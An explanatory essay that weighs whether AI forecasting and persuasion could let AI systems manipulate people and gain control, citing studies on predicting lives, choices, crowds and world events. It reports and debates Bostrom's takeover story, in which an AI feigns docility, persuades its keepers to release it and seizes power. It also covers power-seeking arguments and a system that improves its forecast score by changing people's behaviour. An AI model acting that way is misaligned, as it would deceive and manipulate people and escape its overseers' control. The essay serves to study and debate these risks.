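# How far could better prediction of people and events give AI systems the power to manipulate and to gain control?

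## What is the worry, and what does it assume?

Researchers mostly study AI forecasting and AI persuasion separately. Forecasting means giving a probability to a future event, such as the result of an election. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do both. Some people in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI might cause serious harm, have long argued that a system that predicted people and events better than humans do could use its predictions to influence people, and then use that influence to gain money, allies, authority or physical control. In the most extreme versions of this argument, humanity loses control of its own future.

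The worry assumes that better prediction would give AI systems more influence over people, and that more influence would give them more power. Either assumption could be wrong even if the other is right. A system that forecasts very well may have little influence if nobody listens to it, and a very persuasive system may gain little power if its rivals are just as persuasive to the same people.

### Where the worry comes from

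Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the worry its best-known form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six tasks that would matter to an AI trying to take control, and said that an AI which excelled enough at one of them had a "cognitive superpower". The six are intelligence amplification (making AI systems, itself included, more intelligent), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom thought this list more useful than something like an IQ score, because nobody could infer from a score in the thousands what the machine could do. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to the chapter posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, explains that an ability counts as "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, so being slightly better than the best human is not enough.

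Two of the six bear directly on prediction. Strategizing includes forecasting, planning and setting priorities, which an AI could use to reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents. Social manipulation includes modelling how people think, which could help an AI recruit supporters, persuade its keepers to release it from a sealed computer, or sway governments. In Bostrom's takeover story, the AI uses both abilities during a hidden phase of preparation, when it makes its long-term plan, pretends to be docile and finds money and human helpers. It then takes over using technology, such as a new weapon. Bostrom mentions hijacking politics as another route, though perhaps a needlessly slow one, and thinks that a single pliable accomplice would probably be enough. So the amount of persuasion that a takeover needs depends heavily on what else the AI can do, and an AI without a superweapon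 would need far more of it.

Bostrom left open whether an AI could have some of the superpowers for long without the rest. On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence, and said that this might lead to strange outcomes. Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported the remark for Fox News. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, presents it alongside an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk expected "super persuasive super intelligences" to overwhelm many people, possibly including himself.

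Altman's remark made the worry more immediate, because it implied that the danger could arrive before a machine that was better than humans at everything. It is unclear whether he was right about the order. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than the experts. But in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, Linch Zhang has come to think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated AI research.

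### From prediction to influence

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) says that people are easier to manipulate if one can predict how they will respond to what they see or hear, although the paper was written to question how far this goes. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (Jeffrey Heninger, AI Impacts, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which an AI would emulate a person's brain, test many remarks on the emulation, and then make the most effective one to the real person. Heninger suspects that nobody could build such an emulation. But a crude version of the procedure also works. A car dealer who guesses that one customer worries about safety and another about fuel costs can choose between two remarks using only a rough picture of each customer.

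The dealer relies on a conditional forecast, which is a forecast of what will happen if someone takes a particular action. Planning and persuasion need this kind, and a plain forecast cannot stand in for it. Suppose an analyst gives a bill a 60 percent chance of passing. The figure may be perfectly sound and still give a lobbyist no idea what to do. The lobbyist needs other figures: say, 70 percent after a phone call to the committee's wavering chair, and 55 percent without one. In the notation of probability, the analyst has estimated P(pass), while the lobbyist wants

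P(pass | do(call)) − P(pass | do(no call)),

where "do" marks an action that someone takes on purpose, as opposed to a fact that someone merely observes. In this example the call is worth 15 percentage points.

Patterns that work well for plain forecasts can mislead about conditional ones. For example, lobbyists may phone most often about bills that were going to pass anyway. Calls would then predict success without causing it, and a forecaster who relied on this pattern would be good at predicting which bills pass but bad at predicting what difference a call would make. A good record on plain forecasts is therefore only indirect evidence that a system could steer anyone. AI Impacts argues more generally that high skill at many tasks requires predicting what would follow from one's own choices.

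Conditional forecasts also differ in their horizon, meaning how far ahead they reach. The dealer predicts the customer's next sentence, a few seconds ahead. Someone who plans to win an election or overthrow a government has to predict the reactions of many people, some of them hostile, months ahead.

Plain forecasts have one use that requires neither influence over anyone nor skill at conversation. An investor who knows which way a price will move can trade on it and later use the money to buy influence, which skips the first link.

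### Fair and unfair persuasion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as one form of persuasion. Rational persuasion offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the listener's judgement by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. The study distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which removes options by force, and from nudging, which changes how options are presented.

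Other writers use "persuasion" only for fair influence. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes it as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. The wider usage better suits a question about power, because a password gives an AI system the same access whether the owner revealed it in response to an honest argument or a lie.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024), which supplied the definitions that the DeepMind study builds on, says the distinction between fair and unfair persuasion "is hard to sustain in practice". It mentions a fitness coach who argues from proven health benefits. If the coach also plays on the client's shame, one conversation contains both kinds of persuasion, and it is hard to say which of them got the client to the gym. Experiments have the same problem,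 and Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because the change may come from fair arguments as well as manipulative ones.

Linch's definition is broader still. It includes changing people's emotions, attention and sense of who they are, as well as their expectations about one another. If each general comes to believe that all the others support a coup, each may join for that reason alone, which makes the belief true. Linch excludes pointing a gun at someone and simple bribery. The breadth of the definition affects what any given experiment can prove, since a ten-minute chat about tax policy tests only a small part of what a coup plotter does.

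### From influence to power

Power is the ability to achieve one's aims, even against opposition, through money, authority, allies or physical means. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) similarly defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. It separates two causal steps that discussions of "superintelligence" tend to blur. Growing capability may give AI systems power, and that power may lead to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep growing capability from giving AI systems power than rely on making powerful systems benevolent.

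Persuasion matters especially in the first step because an AI that cannot yet do much by itself could, as Tadepalli notes, talk people into doing things for it. Unlike software, people can act physically, and they have bank accounts, keys and votes.

In a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He observed that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without such a gain in power. Greater influence may not bring a matching gain in power either, because winning over one more listener adds power only if that listener controls something, and only until somebody else wins them back.

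Being able to gain power is also different from trying to gain it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a university seminar's outline of the book, lists as one premise that a superintelligence could take control of the Earth's resources, and puts the claims about its goals in separate premises. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep power because it is useful for many different goals. The case for expecting it is that money, allies and freedom from interference help with nearly any large project, such as curing a disease or making a company rich. A system that pursues such a project therefore has a reason to collect them, even if nobody built it to value power for its own sake. Whether real systems will behave this way is disputed.

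The question of ability matters however that dispute is resolved, because many people want power and could use a persuasive AI to get it. AI may also influence people without any plan to do so. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, a live Conversations with Tyler interview from October 2025, Altman explained why accidental AI persuasion worries him more than an intentional takeover.

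### Three claims of different strength

People who disagree about this worry often have different claims in mind. The strongest claim is also the most dramatic, and AI Impacts retells a typical version. An AI in a sealed box says something to its keeper, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice. This sets off a sequence of events too intricate for any human to follow, ending in tiny factories with the power to kill everyone. The AI acts only once and can't correct mistakes, so its forecast of what will happen if it says those words has to hold through every conversation and accident along the way.

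A more moderate claim is that AI could become better at politics and diplomacy than the best humans. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), Linch sorts persuaders into tiers: the median person, the median professional at the job in question, and the human peak, such as Zhou Enlai in diplomacy or Bill Clinton in face-to-face politics. A superhuman persuader would be meaningfully better than the peak in several important respects. It could work as diplomats do, by saying something, watching how the other side reacts and adjusting. It would not need hypnosis or a phrase that takes control of the listener's mind. Many of its forecasts would only need to cover the next reply or meeting, and a wrong one might spoil a round of talks without ruining the larger plan.

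The weakest claim is that AI gives its user a modest edge, which rivals can match by using AI themselves. Two election campaigns with equally good AI advisers may both become far more skilful than any campaign today without either gaining much on the other. Neither would have a superpower by Bostrom's standard, since the rest of civilization includes the rival's AI. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Slightly super persuasion will do* expects power to spread out in such a world, because many more people could compete for influence. That outcome depends on roughly equal access, which would not exist if one group had the best system to itself for a year.

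An argument can refute the story of the single remark without refuting the story of the superhuman diplomat. The best example is the argument from chaos, which holds that in some systems tiny differences grow so quickly that no intelligence can predict the details for long. Heninger thinks this makes the story of the single remark "ridiculous", but adds that the story is not a crux for many people who worry about AI. Human diplomats work under the same uncertainty, and some of them still do much better than others. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to such arguments, points out that if the prevalence of chaos showed that a superintelligence could not plan its way to its goals, it would show the same about humans, who plainly do plan. The diplomat's advantage depends on how much predictable structure humans have so far failed to find, and Heninger concedes that humans are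 bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable.

An objection to the weaker claim, that an AI could gain power by negotiating better than the best human diplomats, would have to show that those diplomats are already close to the limit of what anyone could do, or that rivals with their own AI tools could keep such a system in check. Evidence that humans are near the limit would also defeat the stronger claim, because an AI that cannot out-negotiate a good ambassador is unlikely to steer the whole world with one remark.

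Bostrom and Linch are the main proponents of the view that AI systems could gain a lot of power. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without peers could prevail over its makers and the rest of the world. Linch defends the claim that AI could become superhuman at politics and diplomacy, and counts persuasion among the most important AI capabilities to worry about.

The doubters dispute different parts of the argument. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman go through Bostrom's superpowers one by one in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They expect AI to have its smallest advantage in long-range strategy, and think humans with AI tools could compete there. Heninger thinks chaos within the brain limits how well anyone could predict a person, and so how precisely anyone could control one. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting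 geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that much of the error in these tasks is irreducible, meaning no amount of skill, data or computing power would remove it.

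## How predictable are people, singly and in crowds?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much forecasting error is irreducible. Narayanan was also one of more than a hundred researchers who co-wrote a well-known attempt to predict the course of people's lives, and the predictions were poor. But a person's life over the next six years is much harder to predict than their next answer to a question, or the average answer of a thousand people, and someone who wants influence may only need these easier predictions.

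### Individual lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest. Sociologists had been following children born in large American cities around 2000, interviewing their parents, their teachers and eventually the children. The organisers gave 160 teams data on 4,242 of these families, with 12,942 variables for each, covering birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit, the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the main carer had been laid off, and whether that carer had taken job training. They could train their models on the true outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers kept back the rest for scoring.

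The score was R², which compares a set of predictions with the laziest possible alternative, giving every family the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is what happened to a family, ŷ is the prediction for it, and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than that average. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, the typical error shrinks by a smaller fraction than the score. At 0.2 it is only about 11 percent smaller than the error from predicting the average for every family, and at 0.05 it is 2.5 percent smaller.

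A simple model with four variables, three of them facts about the mother at the child's birth, did almost as well as the winning entries. Although the teams had used very different methods, their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

Six outcomes is a small sample, and a different six might have been easier to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds …*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) predicted 484 outcomes for the same families, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were far more predictable, such as the child's height (0.62) and the household's income (0.53), but even in the most predictable tenth, the median gain over a single-variable model was only 0.06.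 They used standard machine-learning methods and leave open how newer ones would do with the same data.

A forecast with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose half the families in a city have a 5 percent chance of eviction, the other half have a 15 percent chance, and a forecaster knows which half each family is in. R² is only about 0.03, because nobody can tell which families in the riskier half will lose their homes. But a swindler who preys on people facing eviction would find three times as many victims per hundred phone calls in the riskier half as in the other. Weak predictions can help someone a lot if they can succeed despite being wrong about most individuals.

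Researchers have since tried to get more out of the data by treating a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. The Danish system life2vec does this with people's jobs, diagnoses and house moves. According to *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), it beat other methods on the same national records at predicting early death and aspects of personality. *LifeSentence* (2026) applied a language model to the life histories of about 65,000 people and outperformed traditional models across 18 tasks. These results only compare models, however, and a model can outperform others and still predict badly.

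A Dutch contest gives a better idea of how much the new methods add. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government registers covering about six million people. Others used a survey in which only 1,382 people had known outcomes. Predictions were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. On the registers, a version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model (given extra training on the task's own data) both scored 0.57, while a conventional model built from decision trees scored 0.59. The contest took place in 2024, so a current language model might do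 somewhat better.

The survey produced a better score, 0.76, than several decades of official records on the whole country, though it covered only a tiny fraction of the people. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raised its score, but after a correction for this the survey still scored slightly higher than the records, at 0.63. Its main advantage was that it asked people whether they intended to have a child. A model that used only this intention scored 0.64 before the correction.

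How long a person will live is even harder to predict. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best algorithm had an R² of 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between ages 76 and 82, so it barely distinguished people who died young from people who lived long. Stable traits may be easier to predict than events. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than …* used essays that British children born in 1958 wrote at age 11. A child's writing could predict these traits about as well as a genetic test or an expert's opinion, according to the paper's full title.

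### Individual answers and choices

For somebody who wants to win over a voter, it is more useful to know how the voter will answer the next question or respond to the next offer than whether the voter will be married in six years.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur, a general model of human choices, by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on over 10 million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people outside its training data more accurately than the specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur performs remarkably well but questions whether this makes it a theory of how the mind works. That dispute matters little to someone who wants to steer people. A more relevant limitation is that many of the experiments were simple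 games with a few clear options, in which nobody had a reason to outwit the model.

Centaur learned from many people at once, but other researchers use AI to simulate one particular person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, and also gave them surveys. They then gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version of the study) one person's responses and had it answer other questions as that person would. It picked the person's actual answer 72.8 percent of the time on a standard survey of social attitudes.

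Always picking the most common answer, with no knowledge of the individual, was right 59.3 percent of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time. The copies' accuracy was therefore about two thirds of the way from the first figure to the second. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* described an earlier version of the copies as matching people "85% as accurately" as people match themselves. That sounds more impressive than it is, because the most common answer alone would score about 75 percent on that measure.

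A better model could in principle predict the participants more reliably than they repeat their own answers. If someone answers "yes" to a question four times out of five, more or less at random, two of their answers will agree only 68 percent of the time, but a forecaster who always predicts "yes" will be right 80 percent of the time.

Park and colleagues also had participants play games for real money, such as dividing a sum with a stranger. The interviews didn't help predict their choices. The copies' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time and 0.21 for the participants' own second attempt. The copies played too much as if they only wanted to maximise their own earnings. This failure matters for the worry about manipulation because a manipulator cares about what people do when something is at stake, and two-hour interviews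 about people's lives are evidently more useful for predicting what they say.

*Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, by Tianyi Peng and colleagues, is even less encouraging. Each "digital twin" was a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and other topics. The team then ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, ranging from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no information about the person.

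Part of the gap between the two projects comes from the difference in measures. If 90 percent of people approve of something, a model that always predicts approval is 90 percent accurate, but it cannot identify the other tenth. Predicting the majority view for everyone does not raise the correlation across people. The difference in questions probably matters too, because Park and colleagues tested mostly social attitudes, which surveys and life stories help predict, whereas the twins were tested on new kinds of tasks. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, fall in between. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German survey, tested them on 183 held-out questions from the same survey, and reached 78.8 percent accuracy and a correlation of 0.59 with their best set-up. A copy of a person seems to predict that person's responses well on questions similar to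 the material it was built from, and much less well on other tasks.

### Why averages are easier

The twins often predicted groups better than individuals. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the preprint of the same project, details one study in which people rated their own quantitative skill. The twins' average rating of 3.573 almost matched the human average of 3.579, but their ratings varied less from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.355 against 0.451 for the humans.

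Averages are easier to predict than individuals because individual quirks cancel out. Suppose each of 1,000 voters has an independent 60 percent chance of supporting a bill. The best possible forecast of any single voter is wrong 40 percent of the time, but the total number of supporters will almost always fall between 570 and 630. In general, if the unpredictable part of each person's behaviour has variance σ², the unpredictable part of the average over n independent people has variance σ²/n. The same thing happens within a person when many survey answers are combined into one number. Cantrell and colleagues found that these composite scales had a median R² of 0.06, against 0.02 for other outcomes.

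This helps explain why language models do well at predicting experiments. An experiment measures the average difference between people who received a treatment, such as a message, and people who did not. Predicting that difference is the kind of conditional forecast that persuasion needs, though for a group instead of a person. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

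Ranking treatments by their effects is easier than predicting how large those effects will be. Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology, commenting on the version of this study that later appeared in *Nature*, noted that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. That error might not matter to a propagandist who only needs to choose between messages. The researchers also tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to put people off COVID vaccination, and Bickley warned that a model that refuses to write such posts could still pick the most harmful ones from a list.

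More recent models can also predict the size of effects. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics experiments and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a simpler forecast that used the average effect in the other papers. Astra's squared error was about 39 percent lower than the simpler forecast's, and about 55 percent lower on the smaller set of results where Vivalt could subtract the experiments' own sampling noise. Treated as a rough counterpart of R², these reductions are far above the median of 0.03 for individual life outcomes.

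This ability is weaker in some areas that matter for influence. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 percent accuracy on 276 experiments in real-world settings, but less success with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are central to politics. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. Anyone who hopes to gain much from personalised messages has to predict interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a message works on the young but backfires on the old.

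There is little evidence so far about groups whose members talk to each other. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated small groups that discussed foreign-policy decisions, sometimes with a leader who had the final word. The simulated and human effects were in the same direction in five of six comparisons. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because random guessing would do at least as well about one time in nine, and the original experiments were published in 2022, early enough that the model may have been trained on reports of them.

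### Crowds that copy each other

The 1,000 voters were easy to forecast in total because each decided independently. If they influence each other, or all react to the same news, their quirks no longer cancel. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's behaviour. The variance of the average is then

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

and however large n becomes, it never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of just 0.01, the typical error in the voters' share of support rises from about 1.5 percentage points to about 5. Adding a million more voters would hardly reduce it.

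In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed how strong this effect can be, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. More than 14,000 visitors to their website, Music Lab, could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site assigned the others at random to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors there had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs, the same kind of audience and no downloads, so the experimenters in effect ran the same market eight times.

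The worlds produced different hits. One song, "Lockdown" by 52metro, came 26th of 48 among visitors who chose independently, but 1st in one world and 40th in another. The experimenters measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. It was higher when people could see each other's choices, and higher still when the site listed songs in order of popularity. Quality still had some effect, since the best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well. But for most songs, even complete knowledge of the music and the audience would not have been enough to predict how they would do in a particular world.

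A crowd like this may be easy to influence even though its choices are hard to predict. In a 2008 follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts secretly inverted the songs' popularity rankings. Most of the false rankings then came true, although the very best songs recovered in the long run. The experimenters needed no special forecasting skill to do this, because they controlled what people saw.

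The spread of posts on real social media is also hard to predict. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Travis Martin and colleagues tried to predict how far posts on Twitter would spread, using extensive data on the users, the content and the users' past success. Their best models explained less than half of the variance. They then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network, where they could control how much the forecaster knew. Very accurate prediction was possible in theory, but only if posts hardly differed in quality and the forecaster knew that quality almost exactly. Even slight uncertainty about quality greatly reduced the best possible accuracy.

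### Which limits could a more capable AI lift?

Forecasts about people can fail because the data lack something important, because the model makes poor use of the data, or because the outcome depends on chance. According to Princeton SPIA (2020), Sara McLanahan, who co-led the Fragile Families Challenge, could not tell at the time whether its result was due to luck in people's lives or to important variables that social scientists had missed. To investigate, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families at length for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*.

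Weak models don't seem to be the main obstacle to predicting life events. In both the American and the Dutch contests, very different methods reached similar scores and failed on the same people. In the Dutch one, the five best register models all missed the same 21 percent of the people in the test group who had a child. Data on more people would not have helped much either, since the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 people. A more capable AI given the same records would probably predict somewhat better, but I see no sign in these results of many patterns left to find. Better models help more with forecasting experiments, because that takes general knowledge about people, which they have more of. On the same 21 papers in Vivalt's study, GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 29 percent lower than GPT-5.1's.

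Of the limits on prediction, missing data is the one AI could do most to reduce. The Dutch teams gained most from knowing what people intended, and in Park and colleagues' study, interviews raised the accuracy of predictions about social attitudes to 69.4 percent, from 60.4 percent with demographic facts alone. Collecting such material used to require large teams of human interviewers. A chatbot that people consult every day about their work, health and relationships could gather much of it during those conversations and keep it up to date. But given the results of the games, it is doubtful that this would also improve forecasts of what people do with money at stake.

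Chance is harder to overcome. Sivak and colleagues estimated its share by simulating people whose chances of having a child depended entirely on their age, partnership and wish for one, with only conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure left to luck. A model that knew all the relevant facts about these simulated people scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey task, depending on how many births came from contraceptive failure. The best real model scored 0.76, so models could improve, but not to a perfect score of 1. The highest achievable score for real people is probably lower than in the simulation, because the simulated people never changed their minds or lost their partners. But some of what the simulation treats as luck may have biological causes that better measurements could detect. If Heninger is right about chaos in the brain, it would limit prediction further.

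A forecaster can reduce the role of chance by waiting. Much of what makes a six-year forecast fail, such as an illness or a new job, is easy to see once it has happened, and an AI in regular contact with someone could revise its forecast. Similarly, in Music Lab, a world's early download counts helped predict its eventual hits, and nobody could have had that information at the start.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

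Unlike the weather, people can react to forecasts about themselves. A voter who hears that a candidate is certain to win may stay at home, and a bank may fail because customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt called this "performative prediction" in a 2020 paper of that name, and worked out the mathematics for cases where a model's predictions influence the data it later learns from.

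Suppose a lender predicts each borrower's chance of default and charges more interest when the chance looks high. The extra interest makes repayment harder. Suppose also that a predicted chance of p leads to an actual chance of 0.10 + 0.5p. If the lender predicts 10 percent, 15 percent of borrowers default. If the lender then updates the prediction to 15 percent, 17.5 percent default. After many rounds the prediction settles at 20 percent, which matches the actual default rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. They proved that repeated retraining reaches one if people react weakly enough to the predictions and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If people react too strongly, the predictions may never settle.

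A stable prediction looks perfectly accurate, but another prediction can have a smaller error. If the lender predicted that everyone would repay, and charged accordingly, only 10 percent would default. That prediction would be too optimistic, but its mean squared error would be 0.10, compared with 0.16 at the stable point, because a group in which nearly everyone repays is easier to predict. Ordinary retraining would not lead to this prediction, since it takes the borrowers' behaviour as given. A system that tried different predictions and kept the one with the smallest error could find it, and would then be improving its score by changing what people do.

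## How well do AI systems forecast world events today?

People with political or financial ambitions would most like to foresee events such as elections, wars and interest-rate decisions, which depend on many people who react to one another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions about such events in the 1980s and found that specialists did barely better than chance. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock later described a select group who were good at forecasting and called them superforecasters. Researchers now use superforecasters as a human standard for AI.

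### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill an 80 percent chance of passing and a minister a 30 percent chance of resigning. If the bill passes and the minister stays, the scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.065. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and right scores 0.

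The Brier score also gives irreducible error an exact meaning. Let q be the best probability that anyone could give an event, using everything that is knowable at the time. A forecast of p then has an expected score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Skill can bring the first term down to zero but cannot change the second. In an election where one candidate truly has a 60% chance of winning, even a perfect forecaster should expect a score of 0.24. Because nobody can observe q, an average of 0.24 over many elections might come from perfect forecasts of close contests or from poor forecasts of lopsided ones.

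A score therefore means little by itself. Two forecasters' scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions, or if someone has corrected for the difference in difficulty. Harford notes, for example, that it is easier to predict whether Scotland will declare independence this month than whether Vladimir Putin will be Russia's president at the end of 2030.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasts for 16 races, as they stood the day before the election, with prices on Polymarket, a prediction market where the price of a bet serves as a probability. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that Mary Peltola won in Alaska, where officials were still counting. If Dan Sullivan held the seat instead, the scores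 would be 0.108 and 0.130. The outcome of one race could thus raise both scores by more than the original gap between them, even though the forecasts would be the same.

### The case for a human ceiling

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against viewing intelligence as a scale on which AI overtakes humans, because humans use tools and can make other intelligences, including AI, part of their own. They think AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them.

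Narayanan and Kapoor accept that humans have real limitations, notably speed, which is why machines are so much better at chess. But they think most areas do not require fast calculation or quick reactions. Where a task does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can automate the fast parts and keep control of the whole system. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to far outperform humans at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. In many of the others, they think, much of the error is due to chance and cannot be avoided, and humans already perform close to the limit this sets.

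This is the basis of their two predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans. They consider the one about geopolitical forecasting especially likely to hold if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The one about persuasion needs evidence of a different kind. Narayanan and Kapoor add that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. (A well-calibrated forecaster's 70 percent predictions come true 70 percent of the time.)

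The forecasting prediction depends on q(1 − q) being large for geopolitical events and on (p − q)² already being small for trained humans. The first claim is plausible, but the second does not follow from it. Narayanan and Kapoor present the second as a judgement and do not try to measure it. The most direct way to refute it would be to forecast much better than trained humans do.

Speed may give AI systems an advantage in forecasting. De Neufville writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that human forecasters often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long, whereas a language model can do a week's research in half an hour. For one forecasting question, a system built by the startup Preseen read official Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had argued a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the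 best humans on social and political questions.

### Parity on ForecastBench

Several early claims that AI had matched superforecasters came from tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of studies by the forecasting platform Metaculus and others, explains why such tests are unreliable. A model may have learned the outcome during training or may find it through a search tool that returns newer pages than it should. One system scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, compared with 0.0952 for a human crowd, but an informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

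ForecastBench avoids this problem by using questions about events that have not happened yet. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

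The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about 41 percent of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are all consistent with equal accuracy but do not prove it.

Harford reports that by October the best specialised AI forecasters scored 68.8 on ForecastBench's index and the superforecasters scored 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored just over 61. The index converts a difficulty-adjusted Brier score b into 100 × (1 − √b), so perfect forecasts score 100 and always forecasting 50 percent scores 50. The best humans and AI systems are both much closer to 50 than to 100.

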